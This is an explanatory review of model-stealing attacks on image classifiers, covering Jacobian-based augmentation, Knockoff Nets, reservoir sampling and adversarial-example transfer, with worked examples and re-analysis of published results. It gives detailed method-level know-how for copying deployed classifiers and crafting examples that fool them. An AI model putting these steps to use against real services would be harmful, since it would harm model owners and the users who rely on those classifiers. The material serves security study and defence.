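# Knockoff Nets and Jacobian-based augmentation: how attackers choose queries to steal image classifiers

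## What is model stealing, and why does the choice of images matter?

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the outputs, and trains a second model to produce the same outputs. Image classifiers are the most studied target. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, and 47 of them cover attacks on image classifiers.

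An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, species of bird or grades of eye disease. Companies rent out classifiers through web interfaces. A customer uploads a picture, pays a fraction of a cent and gets an answer, while the network's parameters (the numbers set during training) stay on the company's machines.

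The answer is usually either a probability vector, which gives a probability for every class (say 0.90 for "stop sign", 0.07 for "yield sign" and small remainders for the rest), or a label, which gives only the most likely class. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list forms in between, such as the top few classes with their scores, and expect an attacker to do better the more the interface returns. Some services also explain the answer, for instance by showing how sensitive it is to each pixel. These explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, cite an attack on a digit classifier that reached 95% accuracy with 10 answers that included explanations, compared with 1,000 plain labels.

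The attack has two steps. First, the attacker sends images to the classifier under attack, the victim, and stores each image with the victim's answer. These pairs form the transfer set. Then the attacker trains their own network, the substitute, on the transfer set, much as they would train any classifier but with the victim's answers in place of correct labels. The attacker can send only a limited number of images, the query budget, so they need a rule, called query selection, for choosing which images to send.

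### Stealing through a prediction interface

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), traces isolated work on model stealing back to 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. It starts with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked victim models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services.

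The simplest attack by Tramèr and colleagues needed no training. Logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, computes the probability of a class as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is an input with d features, w is a list of d weights and β is one more number. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to solve for the whole model. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy matched the victim on every input tested. When the interface withheld the probabilities, they could still match several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

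This arithmetic does not work on the deep networks that classify photographs. Three years later, Jagielski and colleagues could recover weights directly only from networks with a single hidden layer, and only with raw, high-precision outputs. For anything larger, they had to learn the victim's behaviour from examples, as most attackers do, which makes the choice of examples important.

### Two reasons to want a copy

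Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for stealing a classifier: theft, where the attacker wants to use or sell it without paying the owner, and reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy on which to practice a different attack.

Attackers usually do reconnaissance so they can make adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a network labels the altered one as a yield sign. A common method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases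 it. This calculation requires the network's parameters. An attacker without them can build a substitute, use it to make adversarial examples, and try those on the victim.

Papernot and colleagues devised Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), which generates synthetic queries from a few real images, for this purpose. They state that they designed it to produce a substitute with decision boundaries similar to the victim's, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. Decision boundaries are the borders in the space of images where the answer changes from one class to another. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) aim instead to steal the model. They query the victim with natural photographs from large public collections and judge the copy by how well it does the victim's job.

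The papers also make different assumptions about the attacker, though in both the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data. Papernot and colleagues give the attacker only the victim's predicted labels and a small set of representative images. The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* receives full probability vectors in the main experiments and has a large supply of images, but need not know what the victim's classes mean.

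### Measuring a copy

Test accuracy is the share of held-out test images that a classifier labels correctly. Relative accuracy is the substitute's test accuracy divided by the victim's, so a substitute with 72% accuracy has a relative accuracy of 0.9× if the victim has 80%. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test images on which the substitute and victim give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made using the substitute that also fool the victim.

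An invented example shows how far relative accuracy and agreement can differ. Suppose a victim labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. Substitute A also labels 80 correctly, but only 65 of these are images the victim got right, and the other 15 are among the victim's 20 failures. Its relative accuracy is 1.0×, but it agrees with the victim on at most 70% of the images: the 65 that both label correctly and up to 5 that both get wrong. Substitute B repeats the victim's label on 95 images, including all the victim's mistakes, and errs on 5 that the victim labels correctly. Its accuracy is 75%, or 0.94× the victim's, and its agreement is 95%. A thief would choose A for its accuracy, but someone planning adversarial examples would probably prefer B.

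Classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b| of the test images. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy can therefore agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the images. At 97% accuracy each, the range narrows to 94% to 100%, so the distinction between accuracy and agreement matters most on hard tasks.

Agreement also depends on which images are used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same answers from one victim, a classifier of small greyscale images of clothing, and varied only the random elements of training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also questions whether copies with high agreement really behave like their victims, since equally accurate models can differ in fairness.

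More accurate substitutes may produce adversarial examples that transfer better, but the evidence is mixed. Papernot and colleagues found that accuracy and transferability rose together across nine network designs on handwritten digits, with a correlation of about 0.88. They still thought the link was weak. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71.42%, but a comparison of three substitutes is weak evidence. It seems safest to report both accuracy and transferability.

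Transferability figures from different papers are especially hard to compare, because larger changes to an image fool more classifiers and papers allow different maximum changes. With the same substitute, Papernot and colleagues measured transferability of 22.35% at a maximum change of ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Oliynyk and colleagues found maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.90 across twelve papers.

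### The image collections

Most experiments use a few public datasets. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, 38 use CIFAR-10 for the victim model's task, 21 use MNIST and 13 use GTSRB.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images (training + test) | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 + 10,000 | Victim's task |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, colour | 43 | 39,209 + 12,630 | Victim's task |
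| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 + 10,000 | Victim's task |
| Caltech256 | Everyday objects | 256 | 23,300 + 6,400 | Victim's task |
| CUBS200 | Bird species | 200 | 6,000 + 5,800 | Victim's task |
| Indoor67 | Indoor scenes | 67 | 14,300 + 1,300 | Victim's task |
| Diabetic5 | Retinal scans, graded for diabetic eye disease | 5 | 34,100 + 1,000 | Victim's task |
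| ImageNet (ILSVRC) | General photographs | 1,000 | 1.2 million | Source of queries; pretraining |
| OpenImages | Photographs from Flickr | 600 | 9.2 million, of which *Knockoff Nets* uses about 550,000 | Source of queries |

### Distillation and active learning

Training one network on another's outputs is older than model stealing. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large "teacher" network into a small "student" and called the technique distillation. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities because they contain more information than the label alone. For example, the teacher may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. To make such differences more visible, the teacher's owner softens the probabilities with a temperature T. If z_i is the network's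 raw score for class i, the softened probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all classes j. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 5.

One of their experiments bears directly on query selection. They removed every 3 from the student's transfer set, so that the student had never met one. After they corrected a single constant, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it labelled 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. The teacher's answers about other digits had contained enough information about 3s. (The other digits are close relatives of a 3, of course. Photographs of furniture might say much less about birds.)

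A model thief has less to work with than a distiller. Orekondy and colleagues point out that the thief has no true labels to correct the teacher's errors, no raw scores to soften, and no access to the teacher's training images. The thief also lacks permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but accuses three rival laboratories of using it illicitly on the company's language model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

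Pool-based active learning is a way of choosing which examples to label. A learner has a large pool of unlabelled images and an "oracle", normally a human expert, who will label any image for a fee. The learner picks the images it expects to learn most from, trains on them once they are labelled, and picks again. If the victim model replaces the expert, this becomes a model-stealing attack, which is why some papers call the victim an oracle. In ordinary active learning, the pool consists of images from the task at hand and the expert's labels are correct. An attacker, however, assembles a pool without knowing what the victim's training images looked like, and receives the victim's predictions, which may be wrong and are returned even for images that belong to none of its classes.

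### Why the images need choosing

An attacker with unlimited queries would not need to choose images, because they could send every possible image and record all of the victim's behaviour. But an image of M pixels, each with K possible values, can take K^M forms. For an MNIST-sized image with 256 shades of grey, that is 256^784, a number with 1,889 digits.

Sampling inputs at random does not work either. Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise as queries, and their substitute models failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the task's images. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues put the chance that a random input resembles the training data of their CIFAR-10 victim models at 0.00001%.

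Cost also limits how many queries an attacker can make. In 2018, image-recognition services charged one to two dollars per 1,000 images, according to Orekondy and colleagues. At those prices, an attack that needs 20 million synthetic queries would cost 20,000 to 40,000 dollars. Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with that of commercial labelling, which would be roughly 2,000 to 2,400 dollars for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 20-million-query attack saves money only if each query costs less than 0.00012 dollars, while an attack that needs 3,000 well-chosen images breaks even at 80 cents per image. Large numbers of queries also make an attack easier for the model's owner to notice.

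An attacker must decide where to get images and which of them to send. JBDA starts from a seed set, a small collection of real images, and alters them. *Knockoff Nets* starts from a query pool, a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and picks from it. *DeepTracer* (2025) still sorts attacks along these lines, with a further group that uses no real images and trains a network to generate the queries. The source of the images may well matter more than how the attacker picks from them. Shafran and colleagues found that having images like the victim's own training data mattered more than the rule for choosing among them.

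## How does Jacobian-based augmentation make its queries?

JBDA makes its synthetic queries in rounds. In each round, the attacker trains a rough substitute on the victim's labels, uses it to work out how to alter the images, and sends the altered images to the victim. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues first described the method in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (2016). They expanded this draft into *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), and some results differ between the two versions.

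### Why the queries start from real images

Seed images keep the queries similar to the images the victim classifies, unlike Gaussian noise, which Papernot and colleagues had tried without success.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) saw the same problem on a larger scale in *PRADA*. They reran an older attack that starts with random points and then searches between them for places where the substitute's answer changes. After 102,400 queries, the substitute reached only 6.3% agreement with a digit classifier on real test digits. On random inputs, it had the highest agreement of the attacks they compared, so the queries had mostly taught it how the victim labels noise.

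### The procedure

JBDA has five steps:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. They choose a network design for the substitute. Knowing that the inputs are images is enough to suggest a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns.
3. They send the images to the victim and store the labels it returns.
4. They train the substitute on the labelled images.
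5. They make one altered copy of every image in the set, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

The alteration in step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of derivatives. F_j(x) is the probability that the substitute gives to class j for image x, and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The Jacobian J_F(x) contains every derivative ∂F_j/∂x_i, the rate at which the probability of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. For MNIST, which has ten classes and 784 pixels per image, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. The attacker needs only the 784 entries for O(x), the label the victim gave.

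They then keep only the sign of each derivative, written sgn, and shift each pixel by a fixed amount λ in that direction. If S(ρ) is the set of images after ρ rounds, the next set is

S(ρ+1) = {x + λ·sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S(ρ)} ∪ S(ρ).

The first part contains the altered images and the second part the old ones. Papernot and colleagues usually set λ to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They reason that the substitute's output varies most along these directions, so the attacker needs more examples there to capture how the victim's answers vary.

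The attacker owns the substitute and can calculate its derivatives exactly. The method never uses the victim's derivatives, so the victim does not have to be a neural network. Papernot and colleagues trained neural-network substitutes to copy five kinds of digit classifier. After nine rounds, the substitutes agreed with four of the victims on 78% to 82% of test images, and with the fifth, a decision tree, on 62.75%. The researchers suspect that the decision tree was harder to copy because its answers jump abruptly from one class to another.

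Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ images after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. If the attacker follows the algorithm as written, the victim labels the whole set again in every round, which would take 12,700 queries over six rounds. An attacker who stores the old answers needs only 6,400. The tutorial code in *mnist_blackbox.py* from CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, sends only the new half of the set to the victim.

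### One step by hand

Take an image with two pixels and a substitute that chooses between classes A and B. Suppose the substitute calculates the probability of A as

F_A(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)),

and the probability of B as 1 − F_A(x). For the image x = (0.5, 0.3), the exponent's bracket is 2 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which gives F_A = 0.60. The substitute therefore labels the image A, without much confidence.

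The derivatives of F_A are 4·F_A·(1 − F_A) = 0.96 for the first pixel and −2·F_A·(1 − F_A) = −0.48 for the second. The derivatives of F_B are the same numbers with opposite signs. With λ = 0.1, the next query depends on the victim's label:

| Victim's label | Signs | New image | F_A before | F_A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, −1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B | (−1, +1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.45 |

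The first pixel affects the output twice as strongly as the second, but both move by 0.1 because the attacker keeps only the sign.

In both rows, the step raises the substitute's probability for the label the victim gave, because the formula has a plus sign.

### Towards the boundary or away from it

This direction is puzzling because Papernot and colleagues designed the method to trace decision boundaries. If the victim and the substitute both classify an image as A, the step moves it deeper into the substitute's region for A, so the new query is further from the substitute's boundary than the old one.

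If the victim answers B, the substitute was wrong about this image, and the step produces a new query just across the substitute's boundary, where it starts to answer B. The victim's label for that query helps to show where the boundary should be. Such disagreements are probably common in early rounds, when the substitute is poor.

Steps away from the boundary can still be useful. A shift of 0.1 in all 784 pixels is a large change, and the victim's label may differ from the substitute's even where the substitute has become more confident. The attacker then finds an error that the original image would not have revealed. But the argument from sensitivity gives no reason to prefer this direction, since moving the opposite way changes the substitute's output at the same initial rate and usually approaches the boundary.

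Later papers often give a formula that moves the image in the opposite direction. Juuti and colleagues and *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describe the new image as x + λ·sgn(∇L), where L is the substitute's classification loss, which is high when the substitute gives a low probability to the victim's label. With the usual loss, L = −ln F_c for label c, the gradient of L is the gradient of F_c multiplied by −1/F_c, so every sign flips. In the worked example with label A, the new image would be (0.4, 0.4), across the substitute's boundary. The later formula is the same calculation as the fast gradient sign method for making adversarial examples, and Juuti and colleagues treat the two as identical.

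*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) uses a third version. Its formula moves the image uphill, as in the original, but omits the sign function, so the step size depends on the size of the derivatives. In the worked example, the pixels would move by 0.096 and −0.048. If the substitute were 99% sure of A, they would move by only 0.004 and −0.002, and the attacker would use a query on a near-duplicate. Papers that report JBDA results may therefore have used quite different queries.

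The original formula can also produce duplicates. Suppose the victim keeps returning A in the worked example and the signs do not change. In the second round, the original image produces (0.6, 0.2) again, while the first altered image produces (0.7, 0.1). After six rounds, one seed has produced a set of 64 images, but these occupy only seven different points. Retraining the substitute between rounds changes some of the signs and reduces the overlap. Juuti and colleagues show on a two-dimensional toy problem that the images still start to overlap if the substitute changes too little between rounds.

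### The attack on MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues tested JBDA on MetaMind, a startup whose customers could upload labelled images and have a classifier trained on its servers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and about 36 hours later had a victim classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They did not know its architecture or training method. MetaMind returned probability vectors, but the researchers used only the most likely label.

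They took 150 seed images from MNIST's test set, kept 50 for validation and expanded the other 100. The substitute had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 200 units. They trained it from scratch in each round, with ten passes over the images.

| Round | Images in the set | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 24.86% |
| 1 | 200 | 41.37% |
| 2 | 400 | 65.38% |
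| 3 | 800 | 74.86% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 80.36% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 79.18% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 81.20% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first 1,600 images. The other 4,800, three quarters of the budget, added less than one percentage point.

Some of the early improvement probably came from longer training. Ten passes over 6,400 images involve about 64 times as many updates to the network as ten passes over 100. Juuti and colleagues repeated the original procedure against their own MNIST victims and got 40.0% agreement from 100 seeds alone. When they used cross-validation to choose the learning rate and the number of passes, and trained with dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting), 100 seeds gave 82.9% agreement before any synthetic query. JBDA's choice of images therefore can't explain all of the gain from 24.86% to 81.20%.

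The attack's real aim was to fool MetaMind, so Papernot and colleagues used the final substitute to make adversarial examples from the MNIST test set with the fast gradient sign method. Transferability rose sharply with the maximum change, ε, from 14.86% at ε = 0.1 to 50.28% at ε = 0.2 and 84.24% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the substitute was therefore good enough for this purpose despite being much less accurate than MetaMind. At the higher settings, MetaMind labelled most digits other than 0 as 4 or 8. For example, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s at ε = 0.25.

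They also tried the attack without any MNIST images. They drew ten examples of each digit on a laptop trackpad and used these 100 drawings as seeds. The resulting substitute had 67.00% accuracy, 14 points lower than with MNIST seeds. Its transferability at ε = 0.3 was 78.72%, less than 6 points lower.

The gap between accuracy and transferability is even wider in the 2016 draft. Its hand-drawn seeds produced a substitute with about 44% accuracy after three rounds, yet transferability at ε = 0.3 was 83.08%, almost equal to the 84.24% from MNIST seeds. However, these transferability figures appear to count only the test images that the attacker could turn into adversarial examples that fooled the substitute. Those were 54.04% of the test images with hand-drawn seeds and 85.04% with MNIST seeds. If so, the attacks fooled MetaMind on about 45% and 72% of all test images respectively. That difference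 would matter more to an attacker who needs to alter one particular image than to one who can pick any image.

### Traffic signs

The second test used GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, with a victim that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves. The task has 43 classes instead of 10, and each colour image contains 3,072 numbers instead of 784, so they used larger seed sets of 1,000 test images for two substitutes and 500 for a third. After six rounds, the sets contained 64,000 and 32,000 images.

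The substitute with 500 seeds was the least accurate, at 60.12%, but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well as those from the other two. At ε = 0.3, transferability ranged from 64.24% to 69.03% across the three. One of the more accurate substitutes had the same layers and differed mainly in having twice as many seeds. Doubling the seeds, and with them the queries, raised accuracy by 11 points without improving transferability. Each setting seems to have been run only once, so small differences in transferability mean little.

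The accuracy figures may be too high because the substitute may have been tested on the same physical signs it was trained on. GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same sign, taken from different distances and angles. Juuti and colleagues point out that the original experiment did not keep the attacker's signs separate from those in the test images.

When Juuti and colleagues separated the signs and used ten seeds per class, the original recipe gave 4.8% agreement from the seeds alone and 16.9% after about 110,000 queries. Agreement may also have been lower than the original 60% to 71% because they used fewer seeds, a different victim, and a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Still, the gap suggests that JBDA copies traffic-sign classifiers much less reliably than the original figures imply.

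### Network design and step size

Attackers do not know the victim's architecture, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether a poor guess ruins the attack. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures, including one that matched the victim's, against their own MNIST victim. The table gives the results after six rounds, with transferability at ε = 0.4.

| Substitute's design | Number | Accuracy | Transferability |
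|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 1 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| Other designs with convolutional layers | 5 | 74.67–79.19% | 61.17–65.95% |
| No convolutional layers | 3 | 68.99–71.25% | 43.48–54.45% |

They conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect, partly because transferability for the eight mismatched architectures levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21% as ε increased. But they also advise attackers not to go above ε = 0.4, since larger changes are easier for people to notice and cause few additional misclassifications. At ε = 0.4, transferability differs by 32 percentage points between the best and worst architectures. An attacker can avoid much of this loss by using a convolutional network, the standard choice for images. The exact number and size of the layers seem to matter less.

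When Papernot and colleagues varied the step size λ, accuracy changed by no more than 3%. Larger steps made training less stable, and smaller ones made it slower. The step size affected transferability more. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly halved transferability, to 10.82%, at ε = 0.25 and lowered it by three points, to 82.07%, at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues instead found that larger steps improved both agreement and transferability on MNIST. But they had also changed the training procedure and the way of making queries, so the best step size probably depends on the rest of the attack. Papernot and colleagues later varied the step's direction from round to round and used reservoir sampling to limit the number of queries.

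### More seeds or more synthetic images

JBDA can produce quite accurate copies of digit classifiers with enough queries. Juuti and colleagues started from 100 seeds, used the original training recipe, and reached 95.1% agreement after 102,400 queries. Li and colleagues started from 2,000 seeds, 200 per digit, and reached about 96% accuracy with 64,000 queries, compared with over 98% for their victims. They also attacked classifiers that only had to tell aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. With 400 seeds and 12,800 queries, their substitutes were almost as accurate as the victims.

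Real images help far more per query than synthetic ones, at least on digits. Using their improved training recipe and no synthetic images, Juuti and colleagues got 93% agreement on MNIST from 50 seeds per class, or 500 queries. The original recipe did only about two points better with 100 seeds and more than 100,000 synthetic queries. On traffic signs, 50 seeds per class gave 47% agreement, 29 points more than five per class. An attacker who can find a few hundred more real images would therefore probably do better to use them before running another round of JBDA. The method makes most sense when real images are scarce, as they might be for an unusual medical or industrial task, although these experiments did not test one.

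### Why accuracy and transferability come apart

Papernot and colleagues did not try to maximise accuracy, which they treated separately from transferability, and later results support that separation. The clearest evidence comes from two MNIST attacks by Juuti and colleagues, each with 100 seeds and 102,400 queries. Both made queries with the loss-gradient version of JBDA, but the first used the original training recipe and the second used cross-validation and dropout. Agreement was almost the same, at 95.1% and 96.0%, so an owner who measured only agreement would have thought the two copies equally dangerous. But transferability was 56.2% in the first attack and 77.0% in the second. For targeted adversarial examples, which have to make the victim give one particular wrong answer, it rose from 10.6% to 28.3%.

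Experiments by Li and colleagues show that the attack's success also depends on the type of victim. Their main victims were generative classifiers, which model what images of each class look like and choose the class that best explains the image. They attacked their JBDA substitutes with projected gradient descent, a stronger method that takes many small gradient steps. At ε = 0.3, these attacks fooled the substitutes almost every time, but four generative victims mislabelled only 32% to 44% of the same images. The victims still mislabelled only 47% to 51% when the attacker had their training images and full probability vectors, so the lower rates don't show that JBDA had produced bad copies. Generative classifiers seem to draw their boundaries differently from ordinary networks, and an ordinary network can match their labels on normal images without matching those boundaries.

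Papernot and colleagues suggest that some substitutes are better than others for making adversarial examples because the signs of their loss gradients match the victim's more closely. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so if the substitute and the victim have the same signs, it makes the same change for both. Test accuracy depends on the labels of unaltered images, so it doesn't measure this match. Two networks can give an image the same label but respond differently to a change in brightness.

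To check this, they compared the signs for substitutes and their victim across the 10,000 MNIST test images. Random signs would match at about half the pixels. The substitutes' signs matched the victim's more often than that near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and the match improved over the rounds of JBDA. Substitutes with lower transferability also had fewer pixels where the signs frequently matched.

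They backed this up with a chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of signs depart from independence. Random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, which rules out independence. But the score is a poor guide to which substitute makes the best adversarial examples. The substitute with the victim's own architecture had the lowest score of the nine but the highest transferability.

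## What do the alternating step and reservoir sampling add?

JBDA doubles its set of images in every round, but the later rounds add little. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made two changes to the method in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. The alternating step reverses, every few rounds, the direction in which the images move, and reservoir sampling limits how many new images the attacker sends to the victim in each round. Both changes also appear in the published JBDA paper of 2017.

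### The alternating step

The plain method uses the same step size λ in every round. The alternating version replaces it with

λ_ρ = λ·(−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋,

where ρ counts the rounds from 0, τ is the number of rounds between reversals, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 3, the step is positive in rounds 0 to 2, negative in rounds 3 to 5 and positive again in rounds 6 to 8. Papernot and colleagues set τ to the number of rounds after which plain augmentation stops helping much. They also tried shrinking the step over time, but this brought no substantial improvement.

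A negative step, unlike the plain step, lowers the substitute's probability for the victim's label, which usually moves the image towards the border with another class. Suppose the attacker starts from the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.3) in the worked example, the victim keeps answering A and the signs stay the same. After three positive rounds, the furthest copy is at (0.8, 0.0), where the substitute's probability of A has risen from 0.60 to 0.90. Another positive step would give the second pixel an invalid brightness of −0.1, which the attacker would have to clip to 0. Three negative rounds instead take a copy of the original image to (0.2, 0.6), where the probability of A is 0.20.

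Alternation does not prevent duplicates. A negative step from (0.8, 0.0) leads back to (0.7, 0.1), which the victim has already labelled. After six rounds, the 64 images in this example still occupy only seven points, but the points now lie on both sides of the substitute's boundary.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that alternating the step's direction helps because synthetic images otherwise leave the valid range after a few rounds and need clipping. This seems plausible for MNIST, where most pixels are black. Clipping cancels any step that would darken a black pixel, while the reversed step brightens it and produces a new image.

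Another possible reason is that the negative phase sends more queries from near the boundary. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) and the later papers that use the loss-gradient formula describe JBDA as pushing images towards class boundaries. But in the 2018 paper's MNIST tests, an attack that queried only real images made more accurate copies than JBDA, so being near a boundary does not by itself make a query better than a real image.

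### Reservoir sampling on five images

Reservoir sampling draws a fixed number of items at random from a list in one pass, without knowing the list's length in advance. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), credits the simple version used here to Alan Waterman and gives the example of records on a magnetic tape of unknown length. In JBDA, the attacker uses it to pick κ images to alter in each round. The attacker knows the length of the list, so any way of drawing κ images at random would work as well.

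Suppose the set contains N = 5 images, numbered 0 to 4, and κ = 2. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a list with N + κ = 7 places and copies the five images into places 0 to 4.
2. They put altered copies of images 0 and 1 into places 5 and 6.
3. For image 2, they draw a random whole number r from 0 to 2. If r is 0 or 1, an altered copy of image 2 replaces the copy in place 5 + r. If r is 2, nothing changes. Say r = 0, so place 5 now holds a copy of image 2.
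4. For image 3, they draw r from 0 to 3. Say r = 3, so nothing changes.
5. For image 4, they draw r from 0 to 4. Say r = 1, so an altered copy of image 4 replaces the copy of image 1 in place 6.

The new set contains the five old images and altered copies of images 2 and 4. The attacker sends only the two new images to the victim. The overwritten copies took some computing time to make but used no queries, because the victim labels the new images only after the pass is over.

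Every image has the same chance of ending up in the sample. If image i comes after the first κ images, it enters with probability κ/(i + 1), because κ of the i + 1 possible values of r let it in. A later image j then replaces it with probability 1/(j + 1), so it survives with probability j/(j + 1). Multiplying these probabilities gives

κ/(i + 1) × (i + 1)/(i + 2) × (i + 2)/(i + 3) × … × (N − 1)/N = κ/N,

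since each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The first κ images enter with certainty, and their chances of surviving also multiply to κ/N. For the five images, the numbers are:

| Image | Enters | Survives image 2 | Survives image 3 | Survives image 4 | In the final sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | – | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
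| 3 | 2/4 | – | – | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 2/5 | – | – | – | 2/5 |

Papernot and colleagues give this probability as 1/N in the text of both papers, which is correct only for κ = 1. If each of the five images had a 1/5 chance, the algorithm would pick one image on average, but it always picks two. The algorithm they print is correct.

### How many queries it saves

The attacker runs the first σ rounds as before, so n seeds grow to n·2^σ images. Each later round adds only κ images. After ρ rounds, the total is

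n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ),

compared with n·2^ρ for plain JBDA. Papernot and colleagues give the example of 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400. Ten rounds then take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. As before, this assumes that the attacker stores the old answers.

Reservoir sampling picks images at random, so it saves queries but doesn't favor informative images. Suppose the substitute's predictions are almost certain for three of the five images above and uncertain for the other two. With κ = 2, the reservoir includes both uncertain images only one time in ten, and misses both three times in ten. The attacker could identify the uncertain images without sending any queries, since the substitute runs on their own machine and gives probabilities for every image.

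### The effect on agreement

Papernot and colleagues tested both changes on five kinds of MNIST classifier. The victims were a neural network, logistic regression, a support-vector machine (which separates classes with the widest margin it can find), a decision tree (which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives an image the label of the most similar training image). The attacker started with 100 seeds and used λ = 0.1, τ = 3, σ = 3 and κ = 400. The table shows agreement on the test set after nine rounds.

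| Substitute | Version | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support-vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Plain | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
| Neural network | Alternating step | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Neural network | Both | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression | Plain | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
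| Logistic regression | Alternating step | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Logistic regression | Both | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

The alternating step requires no extra queries, and it improved agreement with every victim except the decision tree. It raised the neural-network substitute's agreement with the neural-network victim by 11 points.

Adding reservoir sampling to the alternating step lowered the neural-network substitutes' agreement with their victims by 3 to 12 percentage points. The combination beat the plain version for only three of the five victims with these substitutes, although Papernot and colleagues conclude that it is better overall. Agreement fell from 79.68% to 77.22% for the support-vector machine and from 62.75% to 48.62% for the decision tree. With logistic-regression substitutes, the combination beat the plain version for all five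 victims, though by only 0.18 points for nearest neighbour.

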